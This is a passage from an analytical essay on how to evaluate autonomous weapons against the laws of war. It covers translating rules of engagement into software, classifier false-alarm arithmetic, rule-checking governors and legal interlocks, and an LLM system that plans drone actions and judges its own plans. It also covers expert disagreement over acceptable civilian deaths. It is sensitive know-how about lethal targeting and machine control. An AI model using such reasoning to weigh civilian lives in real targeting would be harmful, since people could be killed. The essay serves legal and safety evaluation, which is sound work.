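Part of this dispute is over what "the system" includes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of it, so an owner who turns up the heating for the colleague supplies the reason that the thermostat lacks. They also accept that engineers can keep a self-driving car under control by giving it a separate lane, away from the cyclists it can't handle. So Wood is right that, in practice, a weapon need not respond to a fact if people have made sure that the fact won't arise. But people can do this only for limits they know about. An officer who knew that the terrain weapon responded to gravel could send it to a desert where only launchers park on gravel, while an officer who knew only its score of 200 out of 200 might send it into the town.

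### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system must track, as long as they are a human's. They could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's. If a commander knowingly used a weapon for an unlawful attack and the weapon tracked the commander's reasons, it would still be under human control on their account, and the commander would be culpable because of that control.

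An evaluator has to choose what the weapon should match, because the commander's decision, the operator's judgment and the law sometimes conflict. In the launcher case, the commander approved the strike at 06:30. If a school bus had pulled up at 06:36, the pilot's reason for holding off would have outweighed the approval, because it was based on a newer fact and the law supported it. A weapon that reproduced only the commander's decision would still have attacked.

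The commander may also be wrong. Suppose he has lost friends on the airfield and wants the launcher destroyed however many residents die. A weapon that matched his reasons would attack too. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, reports that several roboticists think engineers could build basic legal rules into a weapon so that no operator or commander could override them. In one design, by Ronald Arkin, changing those rules requires special permission from two key-holders. Such a weapon's decision would differ from this commander's by design, and the evaluator should not count the difference as a fault.

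A sensible order of priority would put the law first, then the rules of engagement, then the commander's intent within those limits. The operator's judgment would override an earlier approval only on facts that have emerged since. This order doesn't settle disagreements about the law itself, such as the American objection to NATO's rule on a hospital that also houses an enemy command post. Whoever commissions the evaluation has to say which reading applies.

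Mercy, where a soldier declines to shoot an enemy he could lawfully kill, is harder to fit into this choice. Heller points out that the law doesn't require mercy, so a weapon that never held fire in such cases would break no rule. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises the possibility that strict compliance with the law could itself put autonomous weapons at odds with its humanitarian ethos. A force that wants such restraint from a machine would have to write it into the rules of engagement, because no operator will change his mind about firing.

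### Heller's case against the human standard

The order of priority above assumes that human judgment within the law is worth matching. Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, gives reasons to doubt it. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. The relevant question is how well a weapon complies with the law compared with the soldiers it would replace. In a given combat situation, its use is acceptable only if it complies at least as well as they would.
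2. Much of the law depends on what an attacker can see, and recognising objects is something machines do well.
3. Real soldiers perform far worse than the clear-sighted, calm and rational person with whom critics implicitly compare machines.
4. Training does little to change this, whereas the technology will probably keep improving.
5. In some kinds of combat, therefore, machines will probably come to comply better than soldiers.
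6. Where they do, insisting on soldiers means accepting civilian deaths that the machines would have avoided.

In support of the second step, Heller notes that a soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends. A soldier who wants to surrender is protected only once he shows it, for instance by raising his hands or waving a white flag. Heller concedes that some cases depend on judging what people intend, such as when a mother runs after her two children, who are playing with realistic toy guns near a soldier. A person is better placed than a machine to see that it is a game. But Heller adds that if the soldier is a recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours and has recently seen a friend killed, he may well shoot the children.

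Heller is arguing against banning these weapons and against requiring human control during combat, not about how to evaluate them. But if soldiers' decisions are the problem, as he argues, a weapon that reproduces those decisions will reproduce their errors. He prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose lawful targets and check beforehand that the weapon can carry out the mission, with time to think and away from the noise and fear of combat.

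This last point weakens the argument when the comparison is with a headquarters. Heller's third step is mainly about soldiers under fire. A targeting board also works away from the fighting, often with days to consider a target and a lawyer in the room, much as he recommends for programmers. Some of his evidence does extend beyond infantry, including research on groupthink in cohesive groups under pressure and a simulation in which experienced naval air-defence officers showed the same biases as trainees. But a finding that machines outperform exhausted recruits wouldn't show that they outperform the staff process.

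Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, argue that the third step misdescribes the critics, because no criticism they know of depends on people in war being mostly good. They argue that lawmakers wrote the law for fallible human beings, and that the question is one of "compatibility between flawed humans and flawed law". They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an imaginary machine, and want soldiers compared with weapons as they actually perform.

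Replying in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that test. He calls his view a prediction that could turn out wrong, and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He thinks machines may outperform people fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities this may take decades or never happen. Schwarz and Renic also object that a machine has no conception of what a life is worth, and no test could answer that objection. Reason agreement wouldn't satisfy them either, because a weapon can vary its decisions correctly without any such conception.

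### Questions with no independent answer

The first of Heller's six steps assumes that someone can measure compliance. That is true for the question "Is this a tank?", because the answer doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, but the question "Are three deaths excessive?" is different. Heller himself quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the values of lives and military objectives are not fixed, and that people partly set them when they judge proportionality.

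The legal scholar Elliot Winter has proposed avoiding this problem by comparing the number of lives an attack would take with the number it would save. Heller doubts that this always works, because an attacker may have to compare the loss of vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of one tank and its four soldiers. He argues instead that people are no better than machines at such comparisons, and that armies merely assume their officers can make them.

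This may be so, but it undercuts his own conclusion as well. If there is no correct answer apart from human judgment, nobody can show that a machine gets it right more often. So the claim that machines will comply better has a clear meaning only where the answer is obvious, as it is at the extremes. Killing two civilians to destroy a worthless lorry is excessive, and Heller suggests that for a target like Osama bin Laden only massive harm would be excessive. Between these extremes, the usual legal test is what a reasonable commander would have judged, so human judgment is part of the standard and matching it makes sense.

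Reason agreement is the match to look for here. Two reasonable commanders may differ over whether to accept three deaths in the apartment block, so a weapon whose decision matches either commander's isn't clearly mistaken. But any reasonable commander would be less willing to accept those deaths once the aircraft had left the airfield. A weapon that would make the same decision regardless of the military advantage isn't weighing that advantage against the deaths.

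One could also leave the proportionality assessment to the commander instead of the machine. In an exchange described in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), Sebastian Wuschka argued that autonomous weapons can never be entrusted with this assessment. Crootof replied that they needn't be, because it is the commander's alone to make, before deployment. That works as long as the facts the commander relied on still hold when the weapon strikes.

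### A better average with unfamiliar errors

Even where there is a correct answer, a lower error rate may not mean a safer weapon. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) disputes the comparison between people and machines. Heller quotes Bo as saying that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and doesn't necessarily indicate how the same model will perform in new circumstances.

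Suppose, as an invented example, that aircrews misidentify 4 per cent of vehicles everywhere, while a machine misidentifies 1 per cent in ordinary scenes but 50 per cent in scenes with scaffolding. If 2 per cent of the test scenes contain scaffolding, the machine's average error is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98 per cent, about half the crews' rate. In a town under reconstruction, where 30 per cent of scenes contain scaffolding, its average error is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 50 = 15.7 per cent, nearly four times the crews' rate. The machine makes more errors than the crews wherever scaffolding appears in more than about 6 per cent of scenes.

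Heller answers that the objection applies equally to soldiers, because no army can train them for every situation, and that engineers can expose a machine to far more situations than any recruit will see. He also asks what the moral objection could be if a machine's unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable ones. It is hard to find one if the machine's errors do kill fewer civilians in the place where the force will use it. His standard is stricter than comparing overall averages, because the weapon has to do as well as soldiers in the particular combat situation.

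This is difficult because somebody must already know which features make one situation different from another. Officers know from long experience how people fail. For example, they know that tired crews make mistakes, and they can rest them or add a second check. Nobody has comparable experience with a new classifier, and if a hundred munitions run the same software, all of them may make the same mistake before anyone notices it.

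For a munition sent to hunt launchers, this suggests different standards for different decisions. Its identifications should match the facts, including in scenes that separate the launcher from its usual surroundings, because matching the analysts instead would copy their mistakes. It should follow the rule that sets the casualty threshold. When it judges whether the expected deaths are excessive, its reasons should agree with those of the commanders who would otherwise decide, unless the force keeps that judgment for a person. It is worth requiring the munition to follow the same steps as human command where one step exists to catch errors in another, as when two staffs must identify a vehicle independently. Comparing its decisions with human ones can serve as a first screen. Frequent disagreement is a good reason to stop and investigate, but perfect agreement is not enough to approve the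 weapon.

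## Translating rules of engagement into machine instructions

Before a munition can follow rules of engagement, somebody has to restate them in terms its software can process, such as coordinates, times, sensor readings and scores. Officers write these rules for other officers, who have similar training and can ask what a phrase means. Software usually can't ask, so the programmer has to settle questions the rules left open. Any of those answers may change a rule, and the evaluator needs to find out which ones did and who chose them.

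### Sorting the clauses

Suppose the force in the launcher case sends a loitering munition to search the town under seven invented rules.

| Clause | Kind | What the evaluator should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack only inside the box on the map, between 05:00 and 09:00. | Measurable | What does the munition do if jamming disrupts its navigation? Must the munition be inside the box, or the target, or the whole blast? |
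| 2. Attack only rocket launchers of the listed model. | Measurable with error | Of the vehicles it flags in this town, how many will be launchers, and what will the others be? |
| 3. Attack only loaded launchers. | Measurable with error | From which angles can the camera see into the tubes? What happens when it can't? |
| 4. Do not attack if you expect to kill more than five civilians. | Exact limit, uncertain estimate | Who or what makes the estimate, from how old a picture of the area? |
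| 5. Attack an escort vehicle only if its crew shows hostile intent. | Judgment | Which visible signs stand in for intent, who chose them, and which civilians show them too? |
| 6. Do not attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive. | Judgment | Who weighs the harm, and what do they know about the launcher's importance that morning? |
| 7. Take all feasible precautions, and break off if the target proves not to be military. | Judgment | Which precautions did the staff take before launch? Which facts can still stop the attack, and what would detect them? |

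The clause on place and time is the easiest to encode and test. An engineer can feed the munition false satellite signals on a test range and see whether it leaves its permitted area.

The word "expect" makes Clause 4 ambiguous, even though a computer can easily compare a number with five. An average of three deaths could mean that three people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing thirty people who may be sheltering in a basement. Both cases satisfy the clause if the programmer takes "expect" to mean the average. An officer might well treat them differently, but the written rule doesn't specify how to distinguish them.

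A programmer can encode only the outward signs of hostile intent. A pickup speeding towards the launcher may be carrying the launcher's escort, or a father on his way to fetch his children. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards this as a reason to limit what such weapons may attack. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends a treaty that would confine them to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A utility truck becomes a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and fleeing civilians drive trucks of the same shape. Under such a treaty, the munition could attack the launcher but not the pickup.

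Some "feasible precautions" are possible only before launch. The staff could have waited until the residents left for work, issued a warning or chosen a smaller warhead. Most of the evidence on clause 7 will therefore be in the launch records, and an evaluator who reads only the code will miss it.

A force can often replace a judgment with a stricter limit that a sensor can measure. "No attack within 200 metres of a dwelling" can be applied without judging whether three deaths are excessive. It would also have stopped the strike the commander approved beside the apartment block. In some cases, then, the munition would hold fire where the commander would have attacked, but the force would know beforehand roughly which cases those were. If the force can accept losing those targets, such a limit is usually a better translation than a formula that imitates the commander's judgment.

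### How many flagged vehicles are launchers

Clause 2 depends on a classifier, and the usual way of reporting a classifier's accuracy can mislead. Suppose the munition scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. Its classifier finds 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers.

- It flags 0.95 × 20 = 19 launchers and misses one.
- It also flags 0.01 × 980 = 9.8, or about 10, of the other vehicles.

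If a system identifies 95 per cent of 20 valid targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of 980 other vehicles, about 10 of the 29 vehicles it selects, or roughly a third, are not valid targets. The 1 per cent error rate is low, but it applies to far more vehicles than the 95 per cent detection rate does.

The share of flagged vehicles that are not launchers depends heavily on how common launchers are. If *b* is the share of all vehicles that are launchers, *s* the share of launchers that the classifier finds and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged vehicles that are wrong targets is *f*(1 − *b*) / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, as might be the case in a test set, only about 1 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be wrong targets, compared with about 84 per cent if two were launchers. An evaluator therefore needs an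 estimate of how common launchers will be where and when the force uses the munition, and intelligence staff are better placed than the manufacturer to give one.

A commander who would accept one wrong target in twenty needs a classifier that flags about one of the 980 vehicles that are not launchers, instead of ten. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent without the classifier missing more launchers.

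A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the munition attacks only vehicles that both sensors identify as launchers. If their errors are independent, about 18 launchers and 0.1 other vehicles remain on the list, so fewer than one target in a hundred is wrong. If the second sensor accepts half of the vehicles that fooled the first, 18 launchers and about five other vehicles remain, and more than a fifth of the targets are wrong. Mobile cranes could cause this if their heat signature, like their outline, resembles a launcher's.

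The law sets no percentage for reasonable certainty about a target, but the calculation at least gives the commander something definite to accept or refuse. It doesn't distinguish an empty crane from a full school bus, so the evaluator also needs a list of what the ten vehicles mistaken for targets are likely to be.

### Blocking forbidden attacks

One way to enforce rules is to put a checking program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. The roboticist Ronald Arkin described such a program, the ethical governor, in 2008. Engineers write the laws of war as constraints, which describe what must not happen, and the governor blocks any action that would violate one. It can also report which constraint stopped an attack, which helps investigators. Arkin's group demonstrated a prototype in simulation. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented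 Ethics*, counts Arkin's work among the first in-depth attempts to build ethical control into autonomous weapons.

People still have to choose the constraints, and some are hard to write at all. Nallur reports that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportionate. Other researchers built an early governor in formal logic, but its behaviour was also hard to guarantee when rules conflicted, even in simple ways. NATO's sample instruction to engage a Scud launcher at once with any available asset could easily conflict with a clause about civilians, so the evaluator should check which clause prevails in the code.

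*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes adding legal authority to the checking program. A planner would write a mission order in the ordinary format and pair its paragraphs with machine-readable clauses. Each clause gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The officer who approves the order signs it cryptographically, and a register links the machine to that officer. Before the machine acts, a program called the legal interlock allows the act, denies it, or refers it to a named person.

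For some kinds of attack, the order can require that several officers' interlocks all permit it. In the launcher case, these might be the interlocks of the task force commander and the national representative. If the radio link fails, clauses stored on a chip in the machine still apply, and the machine's authority ends at the area and time limits set in the order.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in mountainous terrain and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They have begun simulations that compare the harm done by AI agents with and without the system, but have not yet reported figures. They leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. The interlock would enforce an order's limits and record who set them, which would help with clause 1 and with an inquiry.

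Both designs check only the description of the target they receive, so a working rules engine does not show that the munition obeys the rules. If the classifier reports a crane as a loaded launcher inside the box, the description satisfies every clause about type, place and time. A perfect checking program applied to the 29 flagged vehicles would also approve the ten misidentified ones and log each attack as compliant.

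### Calculating excessive harm

The 2022 design by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, goes much further than Arkin's because it would put all the legal checks in a commander's targeting cycle into software. The system has two parts. The first lists the possible attacks, predicts their results and how likely each one is, and scores each result for military advantage and harm to civilians. Engineers may use neural networks in this part, although people can't easily follow how these reach their outputs. The second part applies explicit tests to the scores, so a person can see which test an attack failed.

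The proportionality test divides the expected harm by the expected advantage and allows the attack if the result is no higher than a threshold, *p*. Suppose that each expected death counts as 1 point of harm, destroying the launcher is worth 10 points while the airfield is full, and *p* is 1. The guided munition that would kill three residents scores 3/10 = 0.3 and passes. The large bomb that would kill twelve scores 12/10 = 1.2 and fails. Once the aircraft have left, the launcher may be worth only 2 points, so the guided munition scores 3/2 = 1.5 and fails too. A commander would change the decision for the same reason, though the system can do so only if someone updates its information about the aircraft.

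The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the scale is arbitrary. If each death counted as 4 points, the guided munition would fail even with the airfield full. If *p* were 1.5, the large bomb would pass. No treaty sets either number. Kwik and colleagues suggest having human annotators score many possible results and training a program to imitate them. This moves the judgment about excessive harm from a commander who knows the case to annotators who scored other cases, perhaps years earlier. An evaluator should ask who the annotators were and how much they disagreed.

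Another formula, for the duty to minimise harm, selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which isn't always the attack that kills the fewest people. Suppose a larger weapon would kill five residents but also destroy a fuel store, for an advantage of 20 points. Its ratio is 5/20 = 0.25, so the formula selects it over the guided munition, whose ratio is 0.3. This choice may be defensible, because the law lets commanders consider the military advantage they would lose by taking a precaution. But a commander who wanted only the launcher destroyed would consider two of the five deaths unnecessary.

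Kwik and colleagues did not build or test the design, which they present as an exploration of what such a system would need. People would still set the system's goals, but the design deliberately gives the machine all of the commander's other functions. The researchers note that a weapon or a decision aid could use only some of the modules. The design's most practical contribution may be that it separates the predictions from the formulas, so an evaluator can test the predictions against facts and have lawyers examine the formulas.

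### Giving the rules to a language model

Instead of converting each rule into a formula, a programmer can give a language model the rules in English. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, built a system of this kind to control drones, ground vehicles and robots at a simulated checkpoint. It works in four steps:

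1. A search program compares the operator's command with 30 written rules and picks the three whose wording is most similar.
2. A language model receives the command, those three rules and the current state of each machine, and writes a plan in a fixed format.
3. The same model, with different instructions, judges whether the plan follows the rules.
4. If the plan passes, the software sends it to the machines, and the judge later checks whether they did what it said.

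The researchers tested four small models that could run on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. They gave each model ten commands, none of which required a decision to strike. One command, to send everything to the east gate immediately, broke a rule that each gate must keep at least one machine. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded on all ten and took 4.17 seconds on average. Qwen-2.5-7B scored zero in the category that tested obedience to the rules.

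A score of ten out of ten is weak evidence, because a system that fails one time in five would achieve it about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). The judge's verdict was also one of the two measures of success, and the judge and the planner are the same model, so they may misread a rule in the same way.

The search step can miss critical rules. Part of its score is the number of words that a command and a rule share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. "Destroy the launcher" and "hold fire if children are present" share no words, so that part of the score is zero for the rule that matters most. In the paper's example of an unknown vehicle at the west gate, the three selected rules cover inspection, identification and restricted zones, but not the ban on lethal force without confirmed hostile intent. A safer design would include every critical rule in every prompt.

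That rule also presents a judgment as a measurement by forbidding lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". No sensor detects intent, so the model has to decide what counts as confirmation. People write the rules and give the commands in this system, but nobody approves a plan before the machines carry it out. Another rule prevents operators from overriding the limits on force.

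Engineers can add a separate checker that doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of the rules. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes languages for writing precise rules, such as which actions need prior authorisation, and programs that enforce them before the model's output becomes an action. This method suits clauses about place and time. For behaviour that nobody can specify so exactly, the paper describes contracts that an agent meets if its probability of complying is at least a stated value. Even if a munition complies in 99 per cent of decisions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

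### Deciding in advance

A commander may also try to make the difficult judgments before the mission, while there is time to think. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before writing one, commanders would work with the weapon in training, trials and simulation, slowing it down if it reacts too fast for people to follow and speeding it up if its missions are too long for an observer to stay alert. The directive would then state what the weapon may do and who is responsible for it.

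For the launcher hunt, a commander might watch slowed-down simulations and notice that the munition keeps diving when a bus enters the street. She could then forbid attacks near the school between 07:30 and 09:00. This rule replaces a fact that the munition can't recognise with a time and place that it can.

Devitt proposes a method and built no weapon or software. She doesn't specify the legal limits that a directive would need, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for a directive to work. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient consents to what doctors will do to her own body, whereas the residents of the apartment block haven't agreed to anything. Patients can also often name a relative to decide whatever the document doesn't cover, but nobody can do this for a munition without a radio link.

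### Whether precautions require human judgment

Lawyers disagree about whether instructions given in advance, however good, can satisfy the duty to take precautions. The main legal text on this duty is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The ICRC reads the law as requiring human judgment about the particular circumstances of an attack. In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful. Its argument relies partly on the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Because this duty continues after orders are given, the ICRC concludes that neither advance instructions alone nor a technical feature, such as a deactivation mechanism, is enough. If another available weapon would let a person intervene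 and so reduce harm to civilians, the law may require the commander to use it instead.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so a machine that did the analysis at least as well as a person would comply. He says the law should require the "best application possible" rather than the best "humanly possible". He goes through the article clause by clause and finds no legal obstacle that technology couldn't in principle overcome. He also says the weapon itself must be able to cancel an attack in response to new evidence, whether that evidence comes from outside or from its own sensors.

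States also disagree about human control. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, who saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system" and regarded human control as a means of protecting civilians. Germany and Greece have said that the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets. Britain has said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable.

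Jensen is right that the article doesn't expressly require a person to judge each target at the moment of attack. Some of his comparisons are less convincing. He borrows Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a target she can't see through cloud, relying on the aircraft's computer and a briefing. But other people have examined that target, whereas nobody has examined the vehicle that a circling munition will choose. He also cites the observation that nobody can call back a thrown rock. But a rock is in the air for seconds and goes where somebody threw it, while a munition may search for two hours.

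The ICRC's argument also has a gap, because the duty to cancel shows that something must respond to new facts, but not that a person must. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog takes a middle position, that the laws of war give people no specific role in decisions to use lethal force but treat only people as combatants, so the legal duties remain theirs. On that view, an officer could rely on a machine's analysis if the evidence about the machine made it reasonable to do so.

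Jensen and the ICRC may reach the same conclusion about most current weapons. Jensen accepts that states must not use an autonomous weapon that can't apply precautions, so he would also reject a munition that can't recognise a school bus, unless the force had kept it away from buses. They disagree about a machine that can judge excessive harm as well as a good commander can. Jensen would allow it to decide, while the ICRC would still require a person to judge. The evaluator should find out which view the government concerned holds before spending money on testing that ability.

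### Why intent resists encoding

Suppose the commander's intent in the launcher case is to keep the airfield working until the last transport aircraft has left. At 07:40 the munition finds a loaded launcher on the only bridge between the airfield and its fuel depot. The box, the hour, the model and the casualty estimate all permit an attack. An officer who knew the intent would wait for the launcher to drive another 200 metres, because destroying the bridge would ground the aircraft the strike was meant to protect.

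A programmer who had thought of this could have added a clause about bridges, but she would then have needed one for the fuel pipeline and another for the road that the ambulances use. Commanders state their intent because they can't complete such a list. That intent matters most in situations the rules don't cover, where a rule-based program has nothing to apply.

Several of the designs include intent but change it in the process. Blycha and colleagues would write it as clauses alongside the rules of engagement, but a clause that permits or forbids a particular act works like any other rule and has the same gaps. Kwik and colleagues represent the commander's goals as minimum scores that an attack must reach. This is more flexible, because a low score for "airfield working" could rule out the attack on the bridge without any clause about bridges. But the software must first predict that losing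 the bridge would cut off the airfield's fuel, which it can do only if its model of the area includes where the fuel comes from.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots that shares its main title with Devitt's chapter, is more optimistic. An earlier assessment had answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the principle of commander's intent could apply to machines, and the paper changes that answer to "yes". In its fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle meets a situation nobody programmed it for and works out a sequence of actions from a machine-readable description of the mission's objectives, constraints and intent. The paper concedes that a machine can't understand these as a person does, but says it can have a working model of them.

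Planning software can find a new route to a goal it has been given, which is a fair answer to the claim that machines can only follow scripts. A goal that no longer serves its purpose is harder to handle. If a munition is assigned to destroy a launcher that threatens departing transport aircraft, destroying it would achieve little once the last aircraft has left. An officer would then question the order, while the software would look for a better way to carry it out. Setting the munition's authority to expire at the aircraft's scheduled departure would deal with this case, but only if they leave on time.

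Since no set of clauses will cover every situation, the evaluator should find out what the munition does when none applies. Under one of the checkpoint rules in Solanki and colleagues' system, the machines fall back on defensive monitoring if someone's intent is ambiguous. A munition searching for launchers could similarly hold fire and report back, though the launcher might then escape or fire its rockets. If a gun defending a ship held fire, the ship could be lost. Holding fire when no clause applies wouldn't have saved the bridge, because the rules did apply there and allowed the attack.

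## Using human decisions as the standard of comparison

Where a rule leaves a judgment open, as the ban on excessive harm does, an evaluator can compare the munition's decisions only with decisions that people make. The comparison therefore depends on which people are chosen. In the launcher case, the pilot could see the street but hadn't studied the intelligence file, while the analysts who compiled the file couldn't see the street. Another commander with the same information might have refused the strike. Before collecting reference answers, the evaluator has to decide who will give them, what those people will know and how long they will have to think.

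### What people get wrong under pressure

Human decisions are a poor standard for questions that have a factual answer. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces were responsible for in Afghanistan. In these cases, troops aimed at civilians they mistook for fighters, rather than hitting bystanders while attacking a valid target.

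In May 2011, for example, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the post every day for a week, and the soldiers expected another attack. They saw no headscarves, so they assumed the people were men, and one person appeared to be carrying a weapon slung across their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one girl and wounded four. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

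The answer can also depend on which member of the force an evaluator asks. In February 2010, analysts watching drone video of a convoy in Uruzgan province told the drone's crew that the convoy included children. The ground team deciding on the strike never learned of this, and helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. An evaluator who took the reference answer from the ground team would record "attack", but the analysts might well have answered "hold fire".

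CNA's figure of one half is a share of casualties, so it doesn't measure how often soldiers who looked at a group of people identified them correctly. CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. That comparison would require counting every time troops considered an attack, including the times they rightly held fire.

The same people also make better decisions in better conditions. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and planned alternatives to heavy weapons before operations began. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent loss of effectiveness. CNA says a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment.

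An evaluator may need two groups of people to compare the munition against. Rested officers with the full file and time to confer can set the standard that the munition ought to meet. Crews who work at the speed of a real mission, with only the information they would have on one, show how well the force would choose targets without the munition. The munition might outperform the crews and still fall short of the officers' standard.

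If the cases come from real strikes, neither group should know how the strikes turned out. Broude and Levy point out in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (2019) that the law requires investigators to consider only the information available when the commander decided. An officer who has seen photographs of the dead may find that hard.

### How far experts agree about civilian deaths

Even with time and full information, experts may disagree about how much harm is excessive. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) measured this disagreement among 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

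Each participant read two cases about a country resisting an unjust invasion. In one, the country could bomb the enemy's main headquarters, which had considerable strategic value. In the other, it could bomb a fairly small air base. Both targets were next to a densely populated area, and the country could not gain the same advantage in a less harmful way. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then stated the largest number of civilian deaths they would allow. They could also answer that they would allow none or almost any number, or that they had no reasoned answer.

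The table shows the median answers reported in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019). The range in brackets covers the middle half of the answers.

| Target | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Air base | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

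According to these figures, between a quarter and a half of the officers would allow a strike on the headquarters that would kill 100 civilians. Two officers picked at random would therefore agree between 50 and 63 per cent of the time, little better than the 50 per cent expected if each tossed a coin. A munition that copied one of them would often make a different decision from the other.

The figures cover only the 99 officers and 66 academics who gave a number for the headquarters, a minority of each group. A few participants gave very large numbers, so the officers' mean was 11,448 although their median was 50.

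To measure reliability, Statman and colleagues divided the interquartile range by the median and proposed 1 as the highest acceptable result. None of the expert groups met this limit for either target. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers did worst, with 5.43 for the same target.

Recruiting veterans would probably not solve the problem, because officers with combat experience answered much like those without it. Nationality mattered more. American academics and officers tended to accept more deaths than their foreign counterparts, and disagreed more among themselves. A panel of Israeli officers would therefore set a stricter standard than an American panel, although both armies teach the same legal rule.

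Politics may matter too. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports six studies of Israelis and Americans in which people on the right accepted more civilian deaths than people on the left, even when the warring countries were fictional. The studies were not about officers, but they are a reason to check whether a panel's members share a political outlook.

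The experts were more consistent about which facts should change the answer. On average, both academics and officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, although the officers' median was 50 for both. The public did not reliably make this distinction. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, reports an earlier experiment on targeted killings in which the judgments of 331 lawyers and legal academics also responded to relevant facts. The experts' higher average for the headquarters gives an evaluator grounds to require that a munition accept more harm for a more valuable target, which is a form of reason agreement, but not to require a particular number.

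Some of the disagreement may be about the facts. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar whose response to the study appears in the same volume as Statman and colleagues' paper, suggests that participants had different ideas of how much military advantage each strike would bring. The cases left this open, as real ones often do. An evaluator can reduce the problem by telling the panel what the strike would achieve, for instance that the launcher would otherwise fire on a full airfield within ten minutes. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about how to weigh the deaths.

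Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who responds there, doubts that the law was meant to yield a number. He argues that it protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the proportionality rule, the attackers had also neglected precautions. On his view, the evaluator should give more weight to whether the force and its munition followed these steps than to whether the munition's final decision matched an officer's.

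A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give guidance in real cases. It proposes treating proportionality as a matter of virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. This standard would be hard to apply to a munition, except by judging the people who designed and launched it.

### Agreement beyond chance

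Once a panel has answered, the evaluator needs to know how much of its agreement would have arisen by luck. Suppose two commanders judge the same 100 cases and each approves 60. They both approve 50 and both refuse 30, and they split on the other 20, so they agree on 80 per cent. But if each had approved 60 per cent at random, they would have agreed on about 52 per cent:

- Both would approve 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent.
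- Both would refuse 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that could have been above chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

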